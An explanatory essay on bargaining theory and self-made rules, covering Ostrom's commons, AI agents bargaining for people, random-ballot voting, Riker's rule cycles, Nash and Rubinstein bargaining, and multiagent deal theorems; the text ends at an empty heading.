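The longest-lived of these arrangements had many rules. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, they clearly defined who could use the resource, and their limits on use suited local conditions and reflected what each user had to contribute. Most users had a say in changing the rules, and monitors checked both the resource and its users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and users had local ways to settle disputes. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and a local official fined anyone who sent more.

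Ostrom's communities and the ranchers had made several of the five kinds of structure for themselves.

| Structure | Shasta County ranchers | Long-lived shared resources |
|---|---|---|
| Offer procedure | None | No common one |
| Enforcement | Gossip, then retaliation against the animals | Monitors, graduated penalties and local dispute settlement |
| Default rights | Owners are responsible for their animals | Defined membership and limits on use |
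| Medium of exchange | A mental tally of favours | No common one, though users owed labour, materials or money |
| Collective decisions | None of their own, but they could petition the county board | Most users could help to change the rules |

This is good evidence that people don't need a central authority to direct their dealings with one another, but weaker evidence that deals alone are enough. The ranchers relied on customs they had never negotiated with each new neighbour, and Ostrom's villagers relied on rules and officials. Both groups also lived in states that could protect their land from outsiders, and one of Ostrom's conditions for lasting success was that governments at least tolerate the users' right to organize. Her principles describe arrangements that lasted, so we can't tell from them how often people try to build one and fail.

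### Krier's proposal for AI agents

Ranchers can keep track of what they owe a few neighbours, but people in a city pass too many drivers to do the same. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI could solve this problem. In Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their wishes and bargains for them with millions of other agents. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might then cost pennies. If so, people could bargain over many conflicts that governments now settle by regulation.

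His main example is a delivery truck. Suppose you have a child with asthma and want fewer diesel fumes on your street. Your agent posts a price for letting the truck through, and your neighbours' agents post theirs. If the prices add up to $4 and a detour would cost the delivery company $6 in time and fuel, the truck's agent pays the $4 and the truck takes your street. If the prices added up to $9, the truck would take the detour. If a neighbour is in labour and must get to hospital, the agents can drop the charge for her car to zero, or even pay to clear its path.

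Each step addresses one of Coase's transaction costs. The agents find the people whom the truck would affect and agree on terms in an instant. Software could enforce the deal by holding the money until both sides had done their part, and a record of past conduct would help others identify cheats. Regulation is much cruder. Krier once lived in a part of London that kept most cars out at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. Under his scheme, taxis could have paid to cut through.

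The truck pays in this example only because the residents have a right to clean air. If trucks had the right to use any street, the residents would have to pay for detours, and a poor family might not be able to afford one. Krier accepts that the starting rights affect who gets rich and which deals people make. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He would also have the public fund basic agents for the poor and let people decide some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes.

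He also relies on the state for other purposes. If the delivery company refuses to pay what its agent promised, a court must be able to make it pay. Agents may not help their users commit crimes. The state must also ban acts that could cause a catastrophe, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, because bargaining can't put a sensible price on them and someone intent on mass murder won't be interested in a deal. He suggests voluntary bargaining clubs to deal with homeowners who hold out for absurd sums. He concedes that no outside power can hold the state to its own promises.

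These concessions leave much more imposed structure in the proposal than talk of replacing regulation suggests. People could offer and demand what they liked within the law, but the state would impose the default rights behind every deal and enforce the deals themselves. Krier himself rejects anarchy and calls the state a "framework guarantor". If his scheme worked, it would show that easy bargaining can replace much of what regulators do, but not that agents can do without imposed rules.

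### When deals become too cheap

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They agree that AI agents will lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also think that cheaper ways to learn people's preferences, verify identities and enforce contracts will make new kinds of market possible. But they expect agents to cause congestion and make prices less transparent, and they think only evidence can settle whether people will be better off overall.

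Congestion is a problem because the effort of making an offer can show how serious someone is. A reader who commented on Krier's essay at Cosmos Institute gave the example of job applications. When a good application took an evening to write, sending one showed that the applicant was serious. AI has made it trivial to send a customized résumé to any number of employers. Suppose an employer used to get 30 applications for a job and now gets 3,000. It has far more to read and can no longer tell who most wants the job. The same reader had been impressed by an AI interviewer and thought such tools might help, but foresaw an arms race with an uncertain outcome.

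Coase's argument can accommodate this, because finding a suitable partner is one of his transaction costs. Applications have become easier to send, but good applicants have become harder to find, so the total transaction cost of a match may have risen. The objection is a bigger problem for Krier's hope that easier communication will lower transaction costs. Another reader of his essay expected bottlenecks as people bargained more, and doubted that suppliers would find it worth the computing power to bargain with every customer. That reader suggested using fairly large institutions as intermediaries.

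Employers could also ask for a small deposit with each application and return it to anyone who turned up for an interview. This would discourage people who weren't serious and waste less than taking up an evening of everyone's time. But a deposit that a rich applicant would hardly notice could put off a poor one, and applicants would need some assurance of getting their money back. Someone would have to decide how large the deposit should be, who holds it and what counts as turning up.

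## The view that bargainers will choose their own rules

Employers and applicants could settle such questions among themselves, once, before anyone applied for a job. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that intelligent agents should often bargain this way. Agents who will deal with each other for a long time can't foresee every case, so they can't write an agreement that fixes the outcome of each one. If Ann and Bob plan to run a stall together for ten years, such an agreement would have to cover hailstorms, lawsuits, and products that nobody has invented yet. They can much more easily agree that Ann will choose the stock, Bob will handle repairs, and they will toss a coin about everything else.

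The economist James Buchanan held an older version of this view. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, he wrote that people must first choose rules they can all accept and then make their own choices within them. Ngo's version also covers countries, companies and single minds, which he thinks are all coalitions of parts that compete and cooperate. He wants one theory of how such coalitions decide, and he has particular rules in mind.

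### Merging into one agent

Ann and Bob might avoid the need for rules by merging, which means handing all their decisions to a new agent built to serve them both. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs if two conditions hold. First, Ann, Bob and the merged agent all judge gambles by their expected utility and agree on the probabilities. Second, the merged agent prefers whatever Ann and Bob both prefer, and is indifferent whenever they both are.

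The reason is that the merged agent's utility can depend only on Ann's and Bob's, since it is indifferent whenever they are. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes gives Ann the average of her two utilities and Bob the average of his, and it must give the merged agent the average of its own. Only a weighted sum behaves like this for every gamble. (It may include a constant, but that never affects a choice.)

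Ngo thinks this leaves too few options. Suppose Ann and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If the merged agent gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4, Ann gets all ten, because each cake adds more to the weighted total if it goes to her. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division has the same value, so the merged agent might choose any of them, and the smallest bribe could decide which. It can't prefer an even split for being fair, since neither utility includes fairness. It can't prefer tossing a coin for the cakes either, because it values the toss at the average of the two results.

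The example depends on Ann and Bob each wanting the tenth cake as much as the first. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, equal weights would give them five each, and weights of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob would give Ann about seven.

One reader of Ngo's essay also argued that agents who value every cake equally should welcome a lopsided merger. Suppose that each day either Ann or Bob, with equal probability, is easy to bake for and the other is hard. A day's ingredients make ten cakes for the easy one or four for the hard one. If Ann and Bob always share the ingredients equally, the easy one gets five cakes and the hard one two, so each averages 3.5 a day. If the easy one always gets all the ingredients, each averages five, so someone who cares only about the number of cakes should gladly take that gamble.

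Ngo agreed, but replied that the merger fails when conditions are even slightly less than ideal, for three reasons. First, it rewards lying, because usually the only way to learn what others want is to ask them. If Ann values one plan at 3 and Bob values a rival plan at 5, a merged agent with equal weights should choose Bob's plan, but Ann can get her own by claiming to value it at 6. Second, the loser will want to leave. If Ann discovers that she will be hard to bake for from now on, she can expect no more cakes, so she has a strong reason to break the agreement. Third, outsiders can skew the result. A friend of Ann's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Ann eats them, and the merged agent might then spend Bob's money on pies for Ann.

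Another reader objected that rational agents would end up with a weighted sum anyway. If another merger would give both Ann and Bob higher expected utility, they would choose it. So they should end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto efficient results. Because they can use lotteries, every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum. Where the frontier is a straight line, as with the cakes, they might have to toss a coin first to decide which weighted sum the new agent will maximize.

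The mathematics is right, but it assumes that Ann and Bob can build any merged agent they like. Ngo is interested in agents who can only combine by consulting one another, like a married couple. A couple could make perfectly consistent decisions if one spouse decided everything and always took the other's wishes into account. Few people would trust a spouse with that much power, since nothing would make the spouse keep considering their wishes. Most couples divide the decisions and accept some inconsistency. Ngo thinks countries make the same choice when they accept the inefficiency of democratic competition. In terms of the four failures, he expects sensible bargainers to accept some waste because they can't trust one another enough to avoid it.

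Programs might have an advantage over couples here. A reader reminded Ngo of Tim Freeman's idea that two AI agents could jointly watch the construction of a successor with known code, after which one of them would give the successor all its resources and shut down. Ngo replied that this helps only if the code makes the agent's goals plain, which a neural network's code doesn't. Even if it did, an agent could first modify itself to be furious whenever it gets no cake, making an exaggerated demand provably true.

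### Rules that work without trust

Ngo concludes that agents who can't verify one another's honesty will want procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules. His standard example is cut-and-choose, in which Ann cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If Ann cuts pieces that she values equally, she is sure of half the cake by her own measure and Bob gets at least half by his, without either having to believe what the other says.

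Even with this procedure, Ann can gain by cutting dishonestly if she knows Bob's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Ann likes both equally but Bob cares only about chocolate. Ann can put 51 percent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Ann gets almost three quarters of the cake. Bob still gets slightly more than half of what he values, so the guarantee holds, but Ann does better than if she had cut the cake into two pieces she valued equally.

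Dividing a cake is an easy case. Ngo proposes different procedures for different parts of a decision. For questions of fact, he would use a prediction market. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays one unit if it rains tomorrow. If Ann thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent, she expects to gain 0.20 by buying it, and she expects to lose if she trades against her real opinion. Ngo draws some support from Andrew Critch, who found that agents with different beliefs would agree to shift influence towards whoever predicts better.

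Ngo proposes auctioning the right to carry out plans. The winner pays its bid and collects whatever the plan earns, so an agent that expects a plan to earn 8 has no reason to bid 12. A prediction market wouldn't work as well, because someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit from predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed must control all the parts. One reader pointed out that an agent might still overbid sometimes to mislead its rivals.

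Neither method works for disagreements about what is worth wanting, because no later event will show who was right. Ngo proposes settling these by random ballot. Everyone votes for an option, and one ballot drawn at random decides the result, so an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. He took the idea from Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which models a person unsure which ethical theory is true as a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

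There is a good theoretical reason for a voting rule to use chance. Two desirable conditions are that the rule never rewards dishonest ballots and never chooses an option that every voter likes less than some alternative. With three or more options, a rule without chance can meet both conditions only by making one voter a dictator. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to rules that use lotteries. These rules can meet both conditions by choosing the dictator at random, and the random ballot is the only one that does so while giving every voter the same influence.

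### Bargaining over a random ballot

Newberry and Ord also expected the random ballot to encourage compromise, since even a large majority would want to win over the few voters whose ballots might defeat it. Suppose Ann and Bob each value their own favourite option at 10 and the other's favourite at 0. If each votes for their own favourite, each can expect 5. If both value a third option at 7, they both gain by agreeing to vote for it.

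They still have to keep the agreement. In the table, Ann's expected utility comes first.

| | Bob votes for his favourite | Bob votes for the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Ann votes for her favourite | 5, 5 | 8.5, 3.5 |
| Ann votes for the compromise | 3.5, 8.5 | 7, 7 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1.5 more by voting for her own favourite, and the same is true for Bob. If the ballots are secret and nothing else binds them, both will break the agreement and end up back at 5 each. The random ballot rewards honest voting when people act alone, and for the same reason it rewards going back on a deal.

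A small change to the rules solves this problem for two people. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) introduced a method in which each voter submits two ballots, one for a possible consensus and one as a fall-back. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. Ann can no longer take advantage of Bob's willingness to compromise, because if she withdraws her support, they both go back to an expected 5.

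In a large group, one stubborn voter could block every consensus. Heitzig and Simmons later designed a method that allows partial agreement, described in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020). A voter who gives an option a rating of 13 promises to approve it if fewer than 13 percent of voters don't. Once the approvals are worked out, the method draws one ballot at random and chooses the most widely approved of the options that voter approves. Suppose three factions have 40, 25 and 35 percent of the votes, and the first two approve a compromise that the third doesn't. The compromise gets a 65 percent chance of winning, and the third faction's favourite gets the other 35 percent. If everybody gives some option a rating above zero, that option is certain to win.

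These methods protect a deal once people have made it, but they don't stop people from bargaining by threat. Ngo concedes that the random ballot rewards voters for starting from extreme positions. Suppose Bob's real favourite is worth 4 to Ann and 10 to him, while Ann's is still worth 10 to her and 0 to him. Without a deal, Ann can expect 7 and Bob 5. Both would gain from a compromise worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Bob, but Ann has no reason to accept one worth 7 to each.

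Bob can change this by announcing that he will vote for something worth 0 to Ann and 9 to him. He likes it less than his real favourite, but now Ann can expect only 5 without a deal, and Bob 4.5. Ann would now gain from the compromise worth 7 to each, so Bob can hold out for it. Ann can make threats of her own, and if the talks then fail, the draw may land on something that was nobody's first choice. (Some theorists have designed bargaining solutions to resist such threats.)

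Applying the same rule to each decision separately can also leave both sides worse off than they need to be. Suppose Ann and Bob face two decisions. Getting her way on the first is worth 10 to Ann, and getting his way is worth 2 to Bob. On the second, the values are reversed. A separate random ballot on each decision gives both of them an expected 6, but if each gives way on the decision they care less about, both get 10. Newberry and Ord saw that the only complete solution is to settle everything in a single decision, which is hopelessly complicated. They would let delegates trade votes across decisions, but trading a vote today for one next year requires another promise that someone has to keep.

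Ngo objected to tossing a coin for the cakes because the loser would want to renege. The same objection applies to a random ballot, which is also a lottery with losers. The temptation to renege is weaker if people vote often and each vote matters little, because today's loser has a good chance of winning soon. Heitzig and Simmons made a similar point about newlyweds, who would be foolish to toss a coin for the right to run the household but might reasonably toss one over everyday choices. The random ballot is therefore least suited to a single large, irreversible decision, where people would most need a way to avoid a fight.

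In an earlier sketch, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asked what would make agreements binding when nobody outside can enforce them. He tentatively answered that an agent which breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to honour the ones it makes today. This reasoning might help a single mind stick to its plans, but it gives Bob less reason to keep a promise to Ann if he will never see her again.

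### Would everyone choose the same rules?

Ngo's boldest claim is that agents who bargain over procedures would in many cases converge on something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He has not proved or tested this conjecture, and he describes the work as vague and tentative. He also accepts that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design.

One reason for doubt is that different groups gain from different rules. Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions under ten voting methods. On a scale from 0 percent for a voter's least-liked option to 100 for the favourite, average satisfaction was about 67 percent under most forms of majority rule, 61 under their method of conditional promises, and 57 under the random ballot. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the results of majority rule. Minorities did much worse under it, and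 Heitzig and Simmons thought that protecting them justified the small loss in average welfare. But a group that expects to be in the majority has good reason to hold out for majority rule, however fair the alternatives are.

William Riker had a more general worry, that a choice between rules could cycle just as a choice between policies can. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" because people want rules for the results they expect from them. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo must choose a rule for assigning pitches at their market, and each knows what they would earn under each rule.

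| Pitches go by | Ann | Bob | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Size of stall | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Last year's sales | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Bob and Cleo would vote to replace seniority with size of stall. Ann and Cleo would then vote to replace size of stall with last year's sales, and Ann and Bob would vote to bring back seniority. Richard McKelvey found cycles like this in votes on policy, and here they occur in votes on rules. A rule for choosing rules would not help, because the three would disagree about that as well.

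*Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), a blog post from the time of the Egyptian uprising, quotes the passage in which Riker drew this conclusion. He expected people who lose under a set of rules to try to change the rules, often successfully. The only difference he saw between rules and tastes was that instability probably takes longer to appear in rules.

The American Constitutional Convention of 1787 gives him some support. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, his study of how the delegates created the presidency, Riker observed that in complicated situations a group often has no option that it would choose over all the others. The delegates first wanted the national legislature to elect the president. In July they switched to special electors, switched back within a week, and returned to electors in September. Yet the Constitution they wrote has lasted more than two centuries, so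 a group can change its mind repeatedly while choosing its rules and then keep them for a long time.

### Why rules might last

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, who had argued that rules keep legislatures stable, acknowledged that Riker's objection had merit but gave several reasons why rules cycle less than policies. Changing a rule often takes more than a simple majority. Those in charge may punish people who try to change a rule and fail, whereas in McKelvey's model people lose nothing by making a proposal. And a group writing a constitution usually compares each draft with its existing arrangement, which limits the changes that can win.

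The history of the United States Senate shows both the strength of these barriers and their limits. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, recounts that in 1806 the Senate, possibly by accident, dropped the motion that would have let a simple majority end a debate. A single senator could then keep a debate going until 1917, when the Senate adopted a way of ending debates after a few members had blocked a plan to arm merchant ships against the German navy. From 1949, senators proposed further changes at the start of almost every Congress, but for many years their opponents kept talking, and the reformers lacked the large majority needed to stop them. Riker was right that the losers would keep trying, but the rules survived many attempts and did not change endlessly as they do in the table.

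Shepsle also thinks that no self-governing group can bind itself. He imagines a Senate leader who announces that the old rules lapsed with the last election and wins a simple majority for new ones. If most members go along, nobody can stop them. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) write in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* that "what humans devise they may revise". On this view, a rule lasts as long as nearly everyone finds it worth following while the others do. This is a stricter requirement than Ngo's incentive compatibility, because even if Ann's best vote in a random ballot is an honest one, she may do better by refusing to accept the result.

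Perhaps the best answer to Riker is that people may agree on a rule when they don't yet know whom it will help. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan looked for this kind of agreement in rules that apply only to the future. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo choose the rule for pitches before they know who will be senior, who will have the biggest stall and who will sell the most. If each is equally likely to end up in any of the three positions, every rule in the table gives each of them an average of 33⅓ units, so none of them has a reason to replace one rule with another. They would also all support any rule that raised the market's total earnings.

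This fits well with Ngo's argument, because agents bargain over rules when they can't foresee the cases. But people can often tell which rule will favour them without foreseeing any cases. A faction with 60 percent of the votes knows that majority rule suits it, whatever the question. The uncertainty also fades over time. After a few years Cleo knows that she is the newest trader and has the best sales, and she will want pitches allocated by sales.

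Riker's cycle also requires that a majority be able to impose new rules on everyone else. If all three traders must consent, as in free bargaining, each can hold out for the rule they prefer, so the danger is again impasse rather than cycling. Ngo suggests that ideal bargaining solutions, such as John Nash's, should in principle determine which procedure to adopt. But Nash's solution requires knowing everyone's utilities, and Ngo wanted incentive-compatible procedures because agents can lie about their utilities.

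## What bargaining theory guarantees when everyone's values are known

Bargaining theorists often begin by assuming that all the parties know what everyone wants, how badly they want it, and what each will get if the talks fail. Few real bargainers know this much, but the assumption lets theorists identify the failures that would happen even without ignorance or lies.

John Nash made this assumption in his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. He listed four conditions that a reasonable agreement between two people should meet, without modeling the talks that lead to it, and proved that only one way of choosing an agreement meets them all.

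### Nash's solution

Ann and Bob can earn 100 units together at their stall, while Ann would earn 20 alone and Bob 30. Nash's first condition is that their agreement should be Pareto efficient, so they should divide all 100 units. The second is symmetry: if two people are in identical positions, they should gain equally. The third, scale invariance, is that the agreement shouldn't depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility. Doubling all of Ann's utility numbers doesn't make her keener on the deal, so it shouldn't change her share. The fourth is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Ann and Bob would settle on 45 for her and 55 for him, a new rule that stops Ann from earning more than 60 should make no difference, because they weren't going to choose those divisions.

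The one agreement that satisfies all four conditions is the one that maximizes this product:

(Ann's utility from the deal − her utility from no deal) × (Bob's utility from the deal − his utility from no deal)

If each person's utility is simply the number of units they earn, the product is largest when they split the surplus equally.

| Ann earns | Bob earns | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
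|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 45 | 55 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

The proof starts by choosing units so that both fallbacks are worth 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each person exactly 1, which the third condition allows. No agreement can then give the two a total of more than 2. If one did, Ann and Bob could hold a lottery that almost always gave them 1 each and occasionally gave them this better agreement, and the lottery's product would be above the maximum of 1. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were available, Ann and Bob would be in identical positions, so efficiency and symmetry would select 1 each. The real problem has fewer options but still includes that one, so by the fourth condition Ann and Bob should still choose it.

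Equal gains follow only if both people care about each unit equally. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her gain. She is then averse to risk, and would rather have a sure gain of 13 units than an even chance of gaining 50 or nothing. The product is now largest when she gains 16⅔ units and Bob gains 33⅓, so she earns about 37 and he earns about 63. Ann does worse because she is more afraid of losing the deal. Nash's solution is therefore a poor guide to fairness, although people often use it as one.

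Nash's theorem assumes that the outcome is efficient, which rules out impasse and waste, so it is also no evidence that bargaining succeeds. To learn whether self-interested people would actually reach an efficient deal, theorists had to model how they make offers.

### Taking turns

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, Ann proposes a division of the surplus and Bob accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal, and they keep taking turns until one of them accepts. Each refusal shrinks the surplus to a fraction d of its previous value, and both of them know d.

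Let x be the share a person can keep when it is their turn to propose. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he can keep x of the smaller surplus, which is worth dx of the present one. He will therefore accept dx and refuse anything less. Ann has no reason to offer more, so she keeps 1 − dx. Her share is also x, because she is proposing, so x = 1 − dx. Solving this gives the proposer 1/(1 + d) and the other person d/(1 + d).

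This assumes that a proposer can expect only one share. To check this, let M be the largest share and m the smallest that a proposer could get if nobody makes threats they wouldn't carry out. Bob can get between dm and dM by waiting, so Ann, as proposer, keeps between 1 − dM and 1 − dm. M − m is therefore at most d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

With d at 0.9, the shares are about 0.53 and 0.47. Ann keeps 26.3 units of the surplus of 50 and offers Bob 23.7. If he refused, he could keep about 53 percent of a surplus of 45, which is also 23.7. So he accepts the first offer. The prospect of delay is enough to produce a deal, and they avoid both impasse and waste.

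Ann gets slightly more than Bob only because she went first, and this advantage fades as offers come faster. Suppose the surplus loses a tenth of its value each day. If they make one offer a day, Ann gets 53 percent and Bob gets 47. If they make one an hour, each refusal reduces the surplus by less than half a percent, and the shares are 50.1 and 49.9 percent. Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as the time between offers shrinks to nothing, the result approaches Nash's solution. Patience still matters, however fast the offers are. If the surplus loses value for Ann twice as fast as it does for Bob, she gets about a third of it.

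Because the order of offers hardly matters when they follow each other quickly, a model with strict turns may be a good approximation to free bargaining, in which people can make offers whenever they like.

The approximation still requires both people to get turns making offers. If only Ann could make offers, she would keep nearly the whole surplus, however fast she made them. Suppose instead that both demand a share at the same moment, and get nothing if their demands total more than the 50 units. Knowing each other's values then hardly helps them, because Bob's values don't tell Ann what he is about to demand. She does best to demand 10 if she expects him to demand 40, and 40 if she expects him to demand 10. Any split can therefore be stable. So can a breakdown in which each demands all 50, because neither could gain by changing their demand alone.

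Very fast offers can cause the same trouble even when people take turns. Eric van Damme, Reinhard Selten and Eyal Winter pointed out in 1990 that money has a smallest unit, such as a penny. If a refusal costs Bob less than a penny, he may as well refuse an offer that is a penny short of what he expects. Almost any division can then be stable, depending on what the two sides expect. Software agents that exchange thousands of offers a second would face this problem, so they may need a shared expectation, such as an equal split, to settle on one division.

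*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* used a version of Rubinstein's game in which the two players lost different amounts from delay. Rationality affected the results, but so did learning and fairness. Players adjusted their opening offers based on the previous agreement and tended to refuse unequal offers.

### Many agents and many items

Nash and Rubinstein each considered two people dividing one surplus. A market has many people who own many things, and none of them can see the best overall arrangement. In 1998 the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm proved that such agents can still reach that arrangement by making any deals they like. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) restates his result and gives a simpler proof.

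In their model, each agent owns some indivisible items and cares only about its own items and money. A deal can move any number of items among any number of agents, with side payments that add up to zero, so whether it is individually rational depends on both the items and the payments. Total welfare is the sum of the values that agents place on the items they hold. It excludes money because the payments cancel out.

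If agents keep making individually rational deals until none remain, they reach an allocation with the highest possible total welfare, whichever of these deals they make along the way. The proof of this theorem has three steps.

1. Every individually rational deal raises total welfare. Each agent in the deal values the change in its items at more than it pays. (If it receives money, its payment is negative.) Adding up over these agents, the total change in value exceeds the total of the payments, which is zero. Everyone else keeps the same items, so total welfare rises.
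2. The deals must come to an end. There are finitely many items and agents, so there are finitely many allocations. Because every deal raises total welfare, the agents can never return to an earlier allocation.
3. They cannot end too soon. Suppose they have stopped, but some other allocation has total welfare that is higher by an amount G. Let each of the n agents pay whatever it would gain in value from moving there, minus G/n. These payments add up to G − G, which is zero, and each agent comes out ahead by G/n. The move is therefore an individually rational deal that they could still make, so they had not run out of deals after all.

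However badly the agents choose their early deals, they can still reach the best allocation. This is more useful than knowing that the best allocation is reachable at all, which is unsurprising because a single deal could always take them straight there. If they run out of time before reaching it, every deal they made will still have improved the allocation.

The cycle of deals among Ann, Bob and Cleo can't arise in Sandholm's model. It depended on two people making a deal that left the third worse off, but in the model a deal can't harm outsiders, because nobody can take another person's items and nobody minds what others do with theirs. The second assumption fails when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, so a deal to buy cheaper coal can benefit both the factory and the coal merchant and still lower total welfare.

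The theorem does not guarantee fairness, since it allows deals in which one agent takes nearly all the gain. It also assumes that agents make every deal that could benefit all of them. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may understate its interest to get a better price, which can cause good deals to fail. The agents also need enough money. Suppose Ann owns a cart that she values at 4 and Bob values at 7. Bob could buy it for 5.5, but if he has no money, Ann keeps the cart and total welfare stays 3 units below its maximum.

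### Deals that are too big to find

The proof also assumes that agents can make deals of any size. If they can make only small deals, they may miss trades that would benefit everyone involved. Suppose Ann has two walkie-talkies and could sell each as parts for 3 units. Bob values the pair at 10, but a single one is useless to him. If they can trade only one item at a time, they get stuck, because Ann wants more than 3 for the first and Bob won't pay anything for it. If they can trade the pair, any price between 6 and 10 benefits them both.

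Bob could buy the first one at a loss and count on getting the second. But once he has paid, Ann can raise the price of the second, so he has reason to be careful. Dunne (2011), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, compares this caution to ignoring a chain letter that asks for $50 now and promises more later.

Bundles of two would solve this problem, but no limit on the size or shape of deals works in every case. Endriss and colleagues proved that for any exchange that can't be split into separate deals among separate groups, there are values for which the agents can reach the best allocation only by making exactly that exchange. This holds even for an exchange involving nine agents and forty items, and even if having more items never makes anyone worse off.

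One-item trades are enough to maximize total welfare if the value of each item to an agent doesn't depend on what else the agent has. Total welfare is then the sum of each item's value to its owner. If that sum isn't as high as possible, some item must be worth more to someone else, who can buy it. Goods that people want in combination, such as adjoining plots of land for a railway, may need more complicated deals.

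Small deals can also fail when there is no money. Suppose Ann has apples, Bob has bread and Cleo has cheese.

| | Has | Likes best | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apples | Cheese | Bread |
| Bob | Bread | Apples | Cheese |
| Cleo | Cheese | Bread | Apples |

Any two-way swap would give one person their favourite and the other their least favourite, so the second person would refuse. All three would get their favourites if Ann gave her apples to Bob, Bob gave his bread to Cleo, and Cleo gave her cheese to Ann.

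With money, all three can get their favourites through two-way swaps. Suppose each person values their favourite at 10, their own food at 5 and their least favourite at 2. Bob gains 5 by swapping his bread for Ann's apples, and Ann loses 3, so he can pay her 4 to agree. Ann can then swap the bread for Cleo's cheese, which gives both of them their favourites. But if each person values their least favourite at 0, Ann loses 5 in the first swap, as much as Bob gains. No payment can then make both of them better off, so the three remain stuck if they can only swap in pairs.

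Such circles are rare in small groups but become common as groups grow. In *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation* (2015), Damamme, Beynier and colleagues simulated agents who each had one item and a random ranking of all the items. Pairs met by chance and swapped whenever both preferred the other's item. The agents ended at a Pareto efficient allocation about 75 percent of the time in groups of 10, about half the time in groups of 14, and almost never in groups of 30 or more.

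The results were better than this suggests, since an allocation can miss Pareto efficiency by very little. Damamme and colleagues gave an agent n points for its first choice among n items, n − 1 for its second, and so on. Once no two agents would both gain by swapping, at least one agent in every pair prefers its own item to the other's. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so there are at least 45 cases of an agent ranking another's item below its own. Each case adds a point, and each agent gets one more point for having an item, so together they have at least 55 points out of a possible 100. Larger exchanges can't guarantee much more. If nobody will accept a worse item than they already have, some starting positions allow no improvement, and the agents may still have only about half the points that a planner could give them.

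Damamme and colleagues proved that two-way swaps always lead to a Pareto efficient allocation when preferences follow a common order. This might be the case with T-shirts, if everyone has an ideal size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. Swaps also gave better results with real rankings of sushi and T-shirts than with random rankings.

Even when one-item deals can reach the best allocation, they may take far more transfers than necessary. Dunne gives an example with two agents and four items in which the first agent starts with nothing and should end up with items 1, 2 and 4, which ought to take three transfers. But half of the 16 possible allocations are worthless, and the only sequence in which every deal raises total welfare takes seven transfers. Along the way, the first agent acquires item 1, gives it up and then gets it back.

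With m ≥ 7 items, the shortest route can require at least (77/256) × 2^m − 2 deals, which is 306 for 10 items and 315,390 for 20. The construction uses a path through the possible allocations in which only consecutive allocations are one transfer apart, so the agents can't take a shortcut. Dunne admits that the values in the example are highly artificial, but also proves a slightly weaker exponential bound for agents who are never worse off with more items.

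Larger deals are hard to find. Three people can divide 20 items in about 3.5 billion ways. Dunne notes that even for two agents restricted to one-item deals, it is NP-hard to decide whether they can get from one given allocation to a better one through deals that each raise total welfare. This means that a fast general method for deciding this would also solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

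The number of agents who can join a deal matters as much as the number of items. Dunne shows that k agents can sometimes reach in one deal an outcome that would take exponentially many deals if each could include at most k − 1 of them. If each deal could include at most k − 2, no sequence of individually rational deals would reach that outcome. Coase counted the search for partners as a transaction cost. These results suggest that finding a deal can take a lot of work even when everyone is honest and all values are public.

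### What people do when values are known

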